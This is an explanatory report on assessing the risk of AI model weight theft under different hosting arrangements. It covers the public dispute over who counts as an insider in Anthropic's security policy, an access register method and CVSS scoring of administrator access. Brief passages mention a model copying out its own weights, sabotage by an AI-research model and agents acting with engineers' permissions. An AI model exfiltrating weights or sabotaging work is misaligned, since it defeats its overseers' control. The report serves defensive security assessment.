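# Scoring the risk of model weight theft under cloud and on-premise hosting, including theft by insiders

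## Model weights, where they are hosted and who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. To answer a question, a language model converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers and converts the result back into text. The model's architecture is the order and layout of those operations, while the weights hold what the model has learned. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. These are stored as ordinary files. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

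Anyone who copies a model's weight files can run the model without the developer. Outside hackers are one danger, but many people already have access to the machines: the developer's engineers, a cloud company's technicians, and the administrators of a customer that runs the model on its own premises. Security teams commonly rank weaknesses with numerical scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for example, rates the severity of technical flaws from 0 to 10, but people with legitimate access may not need a flaw to steal the weights. Scoring the risk of weight theft therefore has to begin with where the weights are and who can reach them.

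### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model would take the computing power to train it, the training data and the developer's methods. A thief with the weights can skip all of this and needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

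Model weights are a single digital object, so a developer can lock them up, count the copies and watch for large transfers. Their size also makes an illicit copy easier to notice. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the techniques and design knowledge behind a model as scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so that nobody can isolate them in the same way. But a thief can shrink the weights. A model still works tolerably with only 4 bits kept for each weight, and RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will do this. For the trillion-weight model above, that cuts two terabytes to 500 gigabytes. Many models also divide their weights among specialised parts called experts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model (125 gigabytes in this example) might carry dangerous capabilities.

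A developer cannot recall or disable stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen card. The weights keep working on hardware that the developer does not control, where updates and account bans have no effect. Copying leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not know about the theft. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

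Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer put in before release. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to weights that a developer publishes on purpose, except that a thief might apply none of the usual mitigations and has no reputation or business to protect. For scoring, this means that defenders can do very little to reduce the harm after a theft, so they have to lower the risk almost entirely by making theft less likely.

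### Stored, in transit and in use

Someone can take weights in three states, and the same person may have access to one state and not another.

Weights are stored on disk in the production copy, researchers' copies and backups. RAND recommends encrypting them strongly, keeping the keys in a separate key management system, and never storing weights on laptops. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at some developers still kept weights on their own machines, though she expected this to become rarer. Stray copies matter because a thief will take whichever copy is easiest to reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup can defeat the protection around a well-guarded production system.

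Weights are in transit when they travel over a network, for example from the cluster that trained the model to the data centres that serve it, or from the developer to a customer. Encryption works well in transit too. Temporary copies made between storage and transit are easy to forget. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, says developers must prevent unauthorised access during temporary storage, as well as during transport and storage at rest.

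Weights are hardest to protect while the model is running, because the processor needs them decrypted in memory. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need. The weights are also exposed outside the main processor. Cohere, which sells hosted models, points out in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that they pass through the memory of the graphics processors, which do most of the multiplication.

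When weights are encrypted in storage or in transit, reading them requires use of the keys as well as access to the files. While weights are in use, access depends on who controls the machine. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the company that supplies the computing hardware can read anything in the host machine's memory unless confidential computing (hardware that shuts the administrator out of a running program) prevents it.

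Ordinary users can also imitate a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. RAND counts this as a way of stealing a model, but it requires no special rights on the host machines, so it raises different problems from those that hosting creates.

### Three hosting arrangements

The host operator is the organisation that runs the machines holding the weights. In developer-owned hosting, the developer runs the model in a data centre that it owns and staffs. In cloud hosting, a cloud provider owns and staffs the data centre. In customer on-premise hosting, the model runs on machines that the customer's administrators manage in the customer's own building.

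"On-premise" usually means hosted on machines in one's own building rather than a cloud provider's, so its meaning depends on who is speaking. A developer that moves a model from rented machines to its own data centre can call the result on-premise, and so can a bank that installs the same model in its basement. RAND reserves the term for the bank's case, where "a separate organization runs the model independently". Pattern Labs and Anthropic use it for deployment to customers, but they also speak of an "on-prem compute service" as the alternative to a cloud provider without specifying whose premises they mean. A claim that on-premise hosting is safer than the cloud could be true in only one of these cases, because different people work near the machines. The developer's site has its own employees, while the bank's has people the developer did not hire and cannot vet or dismiss.

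Four kinds of privileged access give a person a way to the weights:

- Administrator rights on an operating system normally let the holder read its files and inspect running programs.
- The virtualisation layer, or hypervisor, is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Whoever controls it sits beneath the operating systems of all of them and can ordinarily read their memory.
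- Encryption keys open stored and travelling copies.
- Physical access lets a person remove drives, attach devices or tamper with the hardware.

The table shows who usually holds each of these when no special hardware protection is in place.

| Arrangement | Administrator rights | Virtualisation layer | Encryption keys | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-owned | Developer's staff | Developer's staff | Developer's staff | Developer's staff and contractors |
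| Cloud | Developer's staff on the rented virtual machines; provider's operators on the hosts beneath | Provider's operators | Often in the provider's key management service, under rules that the developer sets | Provider's staff and contractors |
| Customer on-premise | Customer's administrators | Customer's administrators | Customer's administrators, who need them to run the model | Customer's staff and contractors |

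Developer-owned hosting involves the fewest organisations, but the number of people with access to the weights can still be large. For a system meant to withstand criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should work with them directly, on an isolated network. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

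The cloud row covers two different services. A provider may rent out bare infrastructure (virtual machines, storage, key management) on which the developer builds its own service, or it may offer the finished model to customers itself, as Amazon does through Bedrock. In the second case, the provider controls more of the software around the weights. In both cases, the provider manages the machines through a set of administrative interfaces called the control plane. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that even where operators cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine, these interfaces can still let them duplicate it or change its security policy. Duplicating a machine that holds weights may well copy the weights too.

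Customers host models on their own premises because they also have secrets to protect. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most of these systems run on, says in its technical documentation that developers protect their models by serving them from the cloud, whereas companies with sensitive data want to process it on machines they control. With ordinary software, on-premise hosting protects the customer's data but not the model, because the customer's administrators hold everything in the bottom row of the table. NVIDIA proposes to deliver the model encrypted and release it only inside isolated hardware, so that the customer would not hold the keys. This is a vendor's design for its own products, and how well it protects the model depends on how well the isolation holds.

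One model can sit in all three arrangements at once. A developer might train it in its own data centre, serve it to the public from a cloud and license a copy to a government agency. RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service and deployment at another organisation. Each may have its own copies and its own administrators. Keeping a model unreleased shortens the list of people near it but does not empty it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts insiders among the threats to models that a developer uses only internally, and copying of the weights among the resulting harms, although it judges that such a model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one. The sensible unit for a list of access is therefore the copy, and the list has to start from the machine that holds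 it. A developer that counts only its own authorised employees will miss the cloud provider's operators and the customer's administrators. (Whether those people are "insiders" is a matter of dispute. They can reach the weights either way.)

### Vulnerability, severity and risk

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, such as a bug that gives an ordinary user administrator rights. Its severity is how bad the consequences would be if someone exploited it. Risk combines the size of a harm with its likelihood, so a severe flaw on a machine that nobody can reach may pose little risk. A minor flaw can also pose a large risk, and this case matters more for weights.

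An administrator who maintains the server where the weights are stored may have permission to read the file. If he copies it to a drive and takes it home, the developer permanently loses control of the model. He has broken his contract and probably the law, but he has exploited no technical flaw, because the server correctly allowed him to read the file. A scan of the server would have found no flaw for a severity score to measure.

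The permission itself was arguably the flaw. RAND recommends that, in systems built to resist insiders, even authorised users should have no direct read access to the weights, because such access "enables trivial copying". But it concedes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, depend on that access. A software patch can't fix a permission that people need for their work, so the developer has to redesign the work or accept some risk and try to estimate it.

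When RAND's experts rated how feasible an attack was, they had to consider together whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether he is willing to, given the costs and risks to himself. The administrator's permissions already give him the means, so the remaining question is whether he is willing. Inspecting the software can't reveal that, and an outsider may be able to bribe or extort him into it.

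Suppose two systems run the same software, with the same vulnerabilities, but 20 people can read the weights file on one and 200 can on the other. Suppose also that each person has a 1 in 500 chance of stealing the file in a given year, independently of the others (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one theft that year is about 4 per cent for the first system and about 33 per cent for the second. Real people do not act independently, and nobody knows the true rate, but any method that looks only at software vulnerabilities will give these two systems the same score.

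An assessor first lists everyone who has access to each copy of the weights in each state, including the host operator's staff. The assessor then scores the flaws that would let someone gain or extend access, and rates the attackers who might use those flaws or recruit people on the list. Next, the assessor records what the scores omit, beginning with everyone who could take the weights without exploiting a flaw. The assessor can compare hosting arrangements only after these steps, because moving from one to another may remove a flaw but add a hundred administrators.

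## Deciding who counts as an insider

A cloud provider's technician who copies a model's weights is an insider by some definitions and an outsider by others. The label doesn't change what he can do, but if a developer promises to resist theft by outsiders and not by insiders, calling him an insider removes him from the assessment before anyone has scored the risk he poses. Anthropic's safety policy set off a public argument about this in November 2025.

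### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, included the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown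 flaws.

A footnote to "internal employees" narrowed the promise. Anthropic called the risk "basic" if the insider had no access, lasting or temporary, to "systems that process model weights", and "sophisticated" if the insider had lasting access or could request temporary access. The company promised robust controls against the basic kind but put the sophisticated kind out of scope, along with insiders working for a state. An administrator whose job already involves access to the weights file therefore fell outside the standard. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so even a careless junior engineer with access to the servers counts as a sophisticated insider.

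The exclusion was broader than in the previous version, which had explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic gave two reasons for broadening it. First, the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards every time) than from theft. The "relatively small number of employees" able to steal the weights therefore hardly changes the risk. Second, the danger from a model that can do AI research lies mostly in sabotage by the model inside the company, which requires no theft.

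The argument about weapons works if the thief keeps the model to himself, as someone stealing for commercial advantage probably would. If he publishes it, many people will have an unguarded model. The number of employees with access affects how likely a theft is but has little effect on how many people end up with the weights. The exclusion also weakens protection against attackers who are still in scope, because criminal hackers commonly get in by taking over an employee's account, and a developer that cannot stop an engineer from copying the weights will struggle to stop a hacker who is using that engineer's account.

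Anthropic defined two kinds of insider risk but did not define "insider" or explain which systems "process model weights". As a result, it is somewhat unclear how many employees the exclusion covers in developer-owned hosting, and unclear whether it covers another company's staff in cloud hosting.

### The dispute over cloud providers

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took up that question in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). Customers could use Anthropic's model Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would offer it too. Habryka inferred that ordinary data centres belonging to all three held copies of the weights. A provider's corporate espionage team, backed by a senior executive, could alter the access logs or redirect a new Claude server to a machine it controlled.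 Once the team had unlimited physical access, he thought it could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had promised in its own policy to resist corporate espionage teams, so it was breaking that policy if it could not resist its cloud providers' teams.

Habryka relied on the list of regions and on the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends protections that he believed most data centres lacked. He had not inspected any data centre. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, but he did not call the company's choice reckless.

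He also anticipated the objection that cloud providers might be covered by the exemption for about ten very capable non-state groups. He argued that a provider's team would need no state backing or previously unknown flaws, because it could physically access the machine. He added that if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, so would far more than ten organisations.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that the cloud providers could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Clinton's two answers are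 compatible because Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard did not cover theft by a cloud executive.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, confirmed that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to support his broad reading of "insider". He thought it natural to group together everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and the company already has a selfish interest in keeping the group small and vetted. At the current level of capability, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he did not think theft by a cloud provider added appreciably to that risk.

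Habryka replied that this reading had absurd results, since Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive, on a promise not to use them, and call that person a high-level insider. He reported that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that they shared his own reading. The poll was informal, and some of the people he named were already critics of AI companies' security. The policy's wording is better evidence for his reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees", and dealt with partners' data centres in a separate clause, which required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard there.

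Habryka also estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Neither figure came from a count, but the first is at least 20 times the second. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he thought that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at partner companies.

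Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different people. Habryka counted everyone who could get at the machines, physically or through an account, because Anthropic had written "access to systems that process model weights" in its policy. He saw no reason to count only authorised people, since a thief by definition acts without authority. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy was worded as it was. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but were not authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to take them.

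Karnofsky later clarified that he counted partners' employees with physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, among the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist. This brought many people back into scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said this was not his call and he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. Habryka thought such protection unlikely. By the end, their dispute over wording had also become one over whether a cloud provider's staff could get the weights out, which neither could settle in public.

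They disagreed about motive as well. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at anything near current capabilities. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 per cent. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 per cent. He pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests at enormous cost to the company. Both estimates are one person's guesses, and the second concerns an attempt, which might fail.

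When the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that Microsoft would lose far more from getting caught than it could gain from theft, Habryka offered a hypothetical case in which 30 per cent of a company's market value depends on having the best model, theft raises its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. The expected gain is then 3 per cent of the company's value, so the theft pays unless getting caught would destroy about 30 per cent of it. Hodak replied that executives facing prison do not reason this way. Habryka was right that some have taken such risks, but his calculation leaves out the personal consequences for the people who would have to give the order.

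### One policy, three results

The exchange contains three tests for whether someone is an insider: whether they work for the developer, have access to the machines, or have authority to handle the weights. The table applies each test to version 2.2 of the policy.

| Person | Works for the developer | Has access to the machines | Has authority to handle the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer who may read the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
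| Developer's recruiter with no access to the machines | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Cloud engineer with authority to handle the weights | In scope, as an outsider | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud technician who can get at the machine but may not read the weights | In scope, as an outsider | Out of scope | In scope |

Whether the technician is in scope depends on which test the assessor uses, even if his job, his badge and the server stay the same. An assessor who uses the machine-access test would not mark Anthropic down for failing to stop him, but one who uses either of the other tests would have to ask how the company stops him.

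Even where the table counts cloud staff as outsiders, it assumes that they act for a corporate espionage team. A cloud technician who steals for himself is neither part of such a team nor an internal employee of Anthropic. No group on the company's list clearly describes him, although the general promise to resist "most attackers" might cover him.

Anthropic's rule for unintentional ambiguity in the policy was to follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) and try to clarify the wording in the next update. The company can settle a case this way, but an outside assessor can't work out the answer from the text. Habryka suggested three changes, in order of preference: an explicit exemption for major cloud providers, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would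 push for a clarification or revision.

### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, does not define an insider. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the old exclusion of sophisticated insiders now appears only in the log of past changes. The footnote that Habryka and Karnofsky argued over is therefore gone, but the new text leaves their question unresolved.

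The new wording is broader in some places. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, a group that now includes "humans as well as AI systems themselves". For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious "employees and other insiders" with the highest level of access could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees and contractors, up to and including the chief executive. Many of these people were sophisticated insiders under the old definition, so the recommendation covers a group that version 2.2 had put out of scope. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

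"Other insiders" might include a cloud provider's operators, but Anthropic does not say so. Its recommendations could also exclude cloud providers in another way. Anthropic recommends that developers calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime, and companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined one, a developer could stop defending against them as companies, whether or not their staff counted as insiders. The developer would still have to defend against a technician acting against his employer's wishes.

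### Other definitions of an insider

CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. This supports Karnofsky's view that an insider can work for another company. The definition gives less support to counting people as insiders based on their access to the machine, since it depends on authorisation. CISA also lists contractors and vendors separately as third-party threats, to show that they are not formal members of the organisation.

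CISA wants organisations to protect themselves against insiders, so its broad definition gives them more people to guard against. But in version 2.2, Anthropic used the category of sophisticated insiders to say whom it would not guard against. Using CISA's definition for that purpose would exempt the very people CISA wants organisations to guard against.

In practice, RAND uses "insider" more narrowly. A commenter on Habryka's post searched *Securing AI Model Weights* for the word and found that the report gives "company employees" as an example of an insider threat, which leaves room for others, but almost always mentions only employees. An assessor who followed RAND's examples and applied its advice on insiders only to the developer's employees would miss most of the people near a cloud-hosted copy.

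The EU's code of practice comes closer to defining insiders by their access. Developers that sign it agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access. The code also treats a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat. It leaves some doubt about whether a cloud provider's technician counts as a contractor's employee or only as a supplier's.

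California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, avoids the problem by requiring them to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. Because developers must address both groups, they gain nothing by moving a person from one to the other. The law does not settle how much protection is enough, but its wording is the safest of these to copy when deciding whom to list.

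### What real cases do to the definitions

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer who worked on the company's AI data centres. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said that over about a year he copied confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, while secretly involved with technology companies in China. The files described the chips, systems and software that Google uses to train and run AI models, and were not model weights.

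By every definition above, Ding was an insider at Google. Google also rents machines to other developers. If an engineer in his position had taken a customer's weights instead, he would have been an outsider to that customer by the employment test and an insider by the machine-access test. The case also shows how an employee with ordinary permissions can get confidential material past a company's monitoring. It is weaker evidence about weight theft, because hundreds of gigabytes of weights are too large to paste into a notes application.

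The evidence in xAI's case is weaker. In August 2025 the company, which develops the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential information about Grok from his work laptop to his own storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are allegations in a civil suit, and an assessor should not count them as a theft based on the complaint alone. They do illustrate why CISA includes people who "had" access, since closing a former employee's account does not remove files he has already copied.

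A leak at Mistral in January 2024 involved actual weights and shows the difference between the definitions more clearly than either of these cases. After a model called Miqu appeared online, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models. No court tested the company's account. If it is right, the leaker worked for a customer to which Mistral had supplied the model, and so would have been missing from a register of Mistral's own employees but included in a list of everyone able to read that copy.

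Contractors may have unusual access to a model without having any access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. The episode involved no theft or access to weights, so the contractors do not belong on a list of people who could copy them. It is still relevant to Anthropic's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders in 2025. The company had expected jailbreaks to be the more likely way for large numbers of people to get a model without safeguards, but in this case the company itself gave people access without one of the main safeguards.

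### A register of access

An assessor can avoid arguing over the word "insider" by first listing who can reach the weights and applying labels afterwards. The list contains each class of people or software that can reach the weights in readable form, meaning that the weights are unencrypted or that the same person or program can also reach the keys. For each class, the assessor records the employer, the type of access and the number of people or programs.

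For each copy of the weights, the assessor identifies every place where it becomes readable and who can get there. The register should include people who have access, people who can request it, and people who can grant it to themselves or others. It should also include any executive who has no account, and so would be missing from a list of accounts, but can order a team to open the server room. Habryka's scenario depends on such a person.

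Software needs its own entries in the list of insiders. A deployment program that fetches the decryption key can copy the weights if someone alters its code, so the assessor records both the program and the people who can change it. AI agents that work with an engineer's permissions can do much of what the engineer can. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list model weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. The number of running agents can change by the minute, so it is more practical to count the separate sets of permissions they use.

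A register for one cloud-hosted copy might look like this. The figures are invented, and nobody appears in two rows.

| Class | Employer | Type of access | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers authorised to read the weights | Developer | Direct read access | 20 people |
| Engineers who can request access | Developer | Temporary administrator rights | 60 people |
| Staff who can change the deployment program | Developer | Indirect, through its code | 30 people |
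| Operators of the virtualisation layer | Cloud provider | Control of the host machines | 150 people |
| Data-centre technicians | Cloud provider and its contractors | Physical | 900 people |
| Deployment program | Developer | Use of the decryption key | 1 set of permissions |
| AI coding agents | Developer | Engineers' temporary rights | 5 sets of permissions |

Using this register, an assessor counts 20 insiders if only people with authority to read the weights qualify, 110 if the developer's employees do, and 1,160 if everyone does. Each figure may be useful for some purpose, but the assessor should state which one a score is based on. Hardware isolation may justify removing or at least discounting the cloud provider's rows. The assessor should make that change openly, with evidence that the isolation works, instead of leaving the rows out from the start because the people in them work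 for someone else.

The developer can fill in its own rows from its records, but may have to ask the cloud provider or the customer for theirs. If the host operator refuses to give a number, the entry should read "unknown", since a blank would look like zero, and include a range if there is some basis for one. Habryka and Karnofsky could disagree about thousands of people largely because no such count was public.

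The register also shows where a developer can reduce access. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. If fewer people and programs can access those clusters, the numbers in their register should fall. A copy of the same model may still be in an ordinary data centre, and that copy needs its own register. Staff leave, providers change contractors and engineers give new permissions to software, so every number needs a date and the name of whoever supplied it.

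## Scoring administrator access with CVSS

An access register lists the people who could take the weights. The next step is to score the flaws that would let someone exceed their access rights, usually with CVSS. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides CVSS scores for almost all known vulnerabilities. CVSS gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs administrator rights to exploit it. This makes sense for ordinary software, where an administrator can already do most of what a break-in would allow, but less sense for weights, because administrators are among the people best placed to steal them and may work for another company.

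FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security teams, owns CVSS and publishes its rules. Version 3.1 dates from 2019 and version 4.0 from November 2023. An assessor needs to understand both, because many published scores still use 3.1 and the two versions can rank the same flaws differently. In either version, an analyst chooses a value for each of several metrics, and a formula or table converts these values into a score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

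### What the analyst records

The base score combines exploitability metrics, which describe how an attacker gets at the flaw, with impact metrics, which describe the damage.

Attack Vector records how close the attacker has to be: Network, Adjacent (on the same local network, for example), Local or Physical. The score rises with distance because, FIRST reasons, more people could attack a machine across a network than could touch it. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an administrator who logs in from home through a remote terminal and then runs a command on the machine is still making a Local attack. A Network attack exploits a flaw in something that listens on the network, such as a web page for managing the server.

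Privileges Required records the rights an attacker must hold before using the flaw. None means no account, Low means an ordinary user's rights, and High means significant control, such as an administrator's. CERT/CC's *Privileges Required*, a reference page from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, gives both the older definition and a newer one, which adds that the metric does not cover how the attacker obtained the credentials. A cloud operator with ten years' service, a hacker using a stolen administrator password and an engineer bribed by a rival therefore all count as High. Under the newer definition, accounts that attackers can set up for themselves generally do not count as a privilege requirement if the attackers can grant themselves the privileges during the attack. An engineer who can approve his own request for administrator rights might therefore count as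 Low.

In version 3.1, Scope records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. FIRST defines the boundary by the mechanism that controls access, such as an operating system or a sandbox. If a flaw in something governed by one mechanism harms something governed by another, Scope is Changed and the score goes up. FIRST's user guide (2019) says that Scope changes when a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read files on the host. It also changes when other processes, including the operating system's kernel, can access data inside a secure enclave built into the processor, an example closer to the problem of cloud hosting.

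Version 4.0 has no Scope metric. Instead, the analyst rates damage to the "vulnerable system", which contains the flaw, separately from damage to any "subsequent system" beyond it. *What's New in CVSS v4* (2023), an article by the security company Rapid7, describes Scope as "often criticized and misused". The replacement is clearer, but it has an odd effect on the scores of host administrators.

The impact metrics are Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability, each rated High, Low or None. Copying the weights is rated High for Confidentiality. It doesn't alter the original files or interrupt the service, so Integrity and Availability are rated None.

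### Five flaws under version 3.1

Suppose that five flaws each expose a model's weights and nothing else. The attacker cannot read the weights beforehand and can read all of them afterwards. None of the attacks needs special conditions or help from another user, so Attack Complexity is Low and User Interaction is None. Only the attacker's position differs:

- An outsider attacks over the network without an account.
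- A remote administrator uses administrator rights to exploit a service that listens on the network.
- A local administrator has the same rights but has to run commands on the machine.
- A host administrator controls a physical machine and reads the memory of a guest, meaning a virtual machine running on it.
- A technician can touch the machine but has no account.

FIRST assigns a number to each metric value.

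| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR), Scope unchanged | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| Privileges Required (PR), Scope changed | None 0.85, Low 0.68, High 0.50 |
| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

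The formula, which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* also sets out, starts by combining the three kinds of damage into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If Scope is unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

If Scope is changed:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Exploitability is a product, so one small number pulls it down sharply:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

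The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is changed. The result cannot exceed 10, and the analyst rounds it up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0, however easy the attack is.

For the host administrator, the calculation runs as follows:

1. ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56.
2. Impact = 7.52 × 0.531 − 3.25 × 0.54^15 = 3.993.
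3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 1.479.
4. Base score = 1.08 × (3.993 + 1.479) = 5.91, which rounds up to 6.0.

The same method gives the other base scores below. The last column applies an adjustment for especially sensitive data.

| Attacker | AV | PR | Scope | Base score | Confidentiality Requirement High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Network | None | Unchanged | 7.5 | 9.3 |
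| Host administrator | Local | High | Changed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Remote administrator | Network | High | Unchanged | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Technician | Physical | None | Unchanged | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Local administrator | Local | High | Unchanged | 4.4 | 6.2 |

All five attackers end up with the same file. The outsider scores 3.1 points higher than the local administrator, entirely because of exploitability (3.89 versus 0.80). Most of that difference comes from Privileges Required, since changing it from None to High cuts exploitability by about two-thirds.

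The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. FIRST had experts sort real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with Deloitte to fit a formula to their judgements. FIRST accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the intended group, so a gap of 0.2 between a technician and a local administrator is no reason to worry more about the technician. FIRST also did not derive the weights from how often each kind of attacker succeeds.

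### Adjusting the score for valuable weights

The base score for a flaw is the same wherever the software runs. NVD publishes base scores but leaves each organisation to make its own adjustments. For model weights, the relevant adjustment is the Confidentiality Requirement, which records how much the organisation would suffer if the data got out. Setting it to High multiplies the confidentiality number by 1.5, from 0.56 to 0.84.

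The adjustment raises the outsider's flaw from 7.5 to 9.3 and the local administrator's from 4.4 to 6.2, leaving the order unchanged. It adds the same 1.8 points to Impact for every flaw with unchanged Scope, and slightly more for the host administrator's. It therefore accounts for the value of the weights but doesn't change how much the score is reduced when an attack requires privileges.

Some of FIRST's advice on this setting could mislead someone assessing weights. FIRST says that a device holding the most highly classified data should normally have a High requirement, but that the analyst may lower it to Medium if the data is encrypted at rest. Medium is neutral, so the score for the outsider's flaw goes back to 7.5. An assessor should lower the requirement only for attackers the encryption would stop, such as a thief who removes a drive, and not for an administrator who can use the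 keys.

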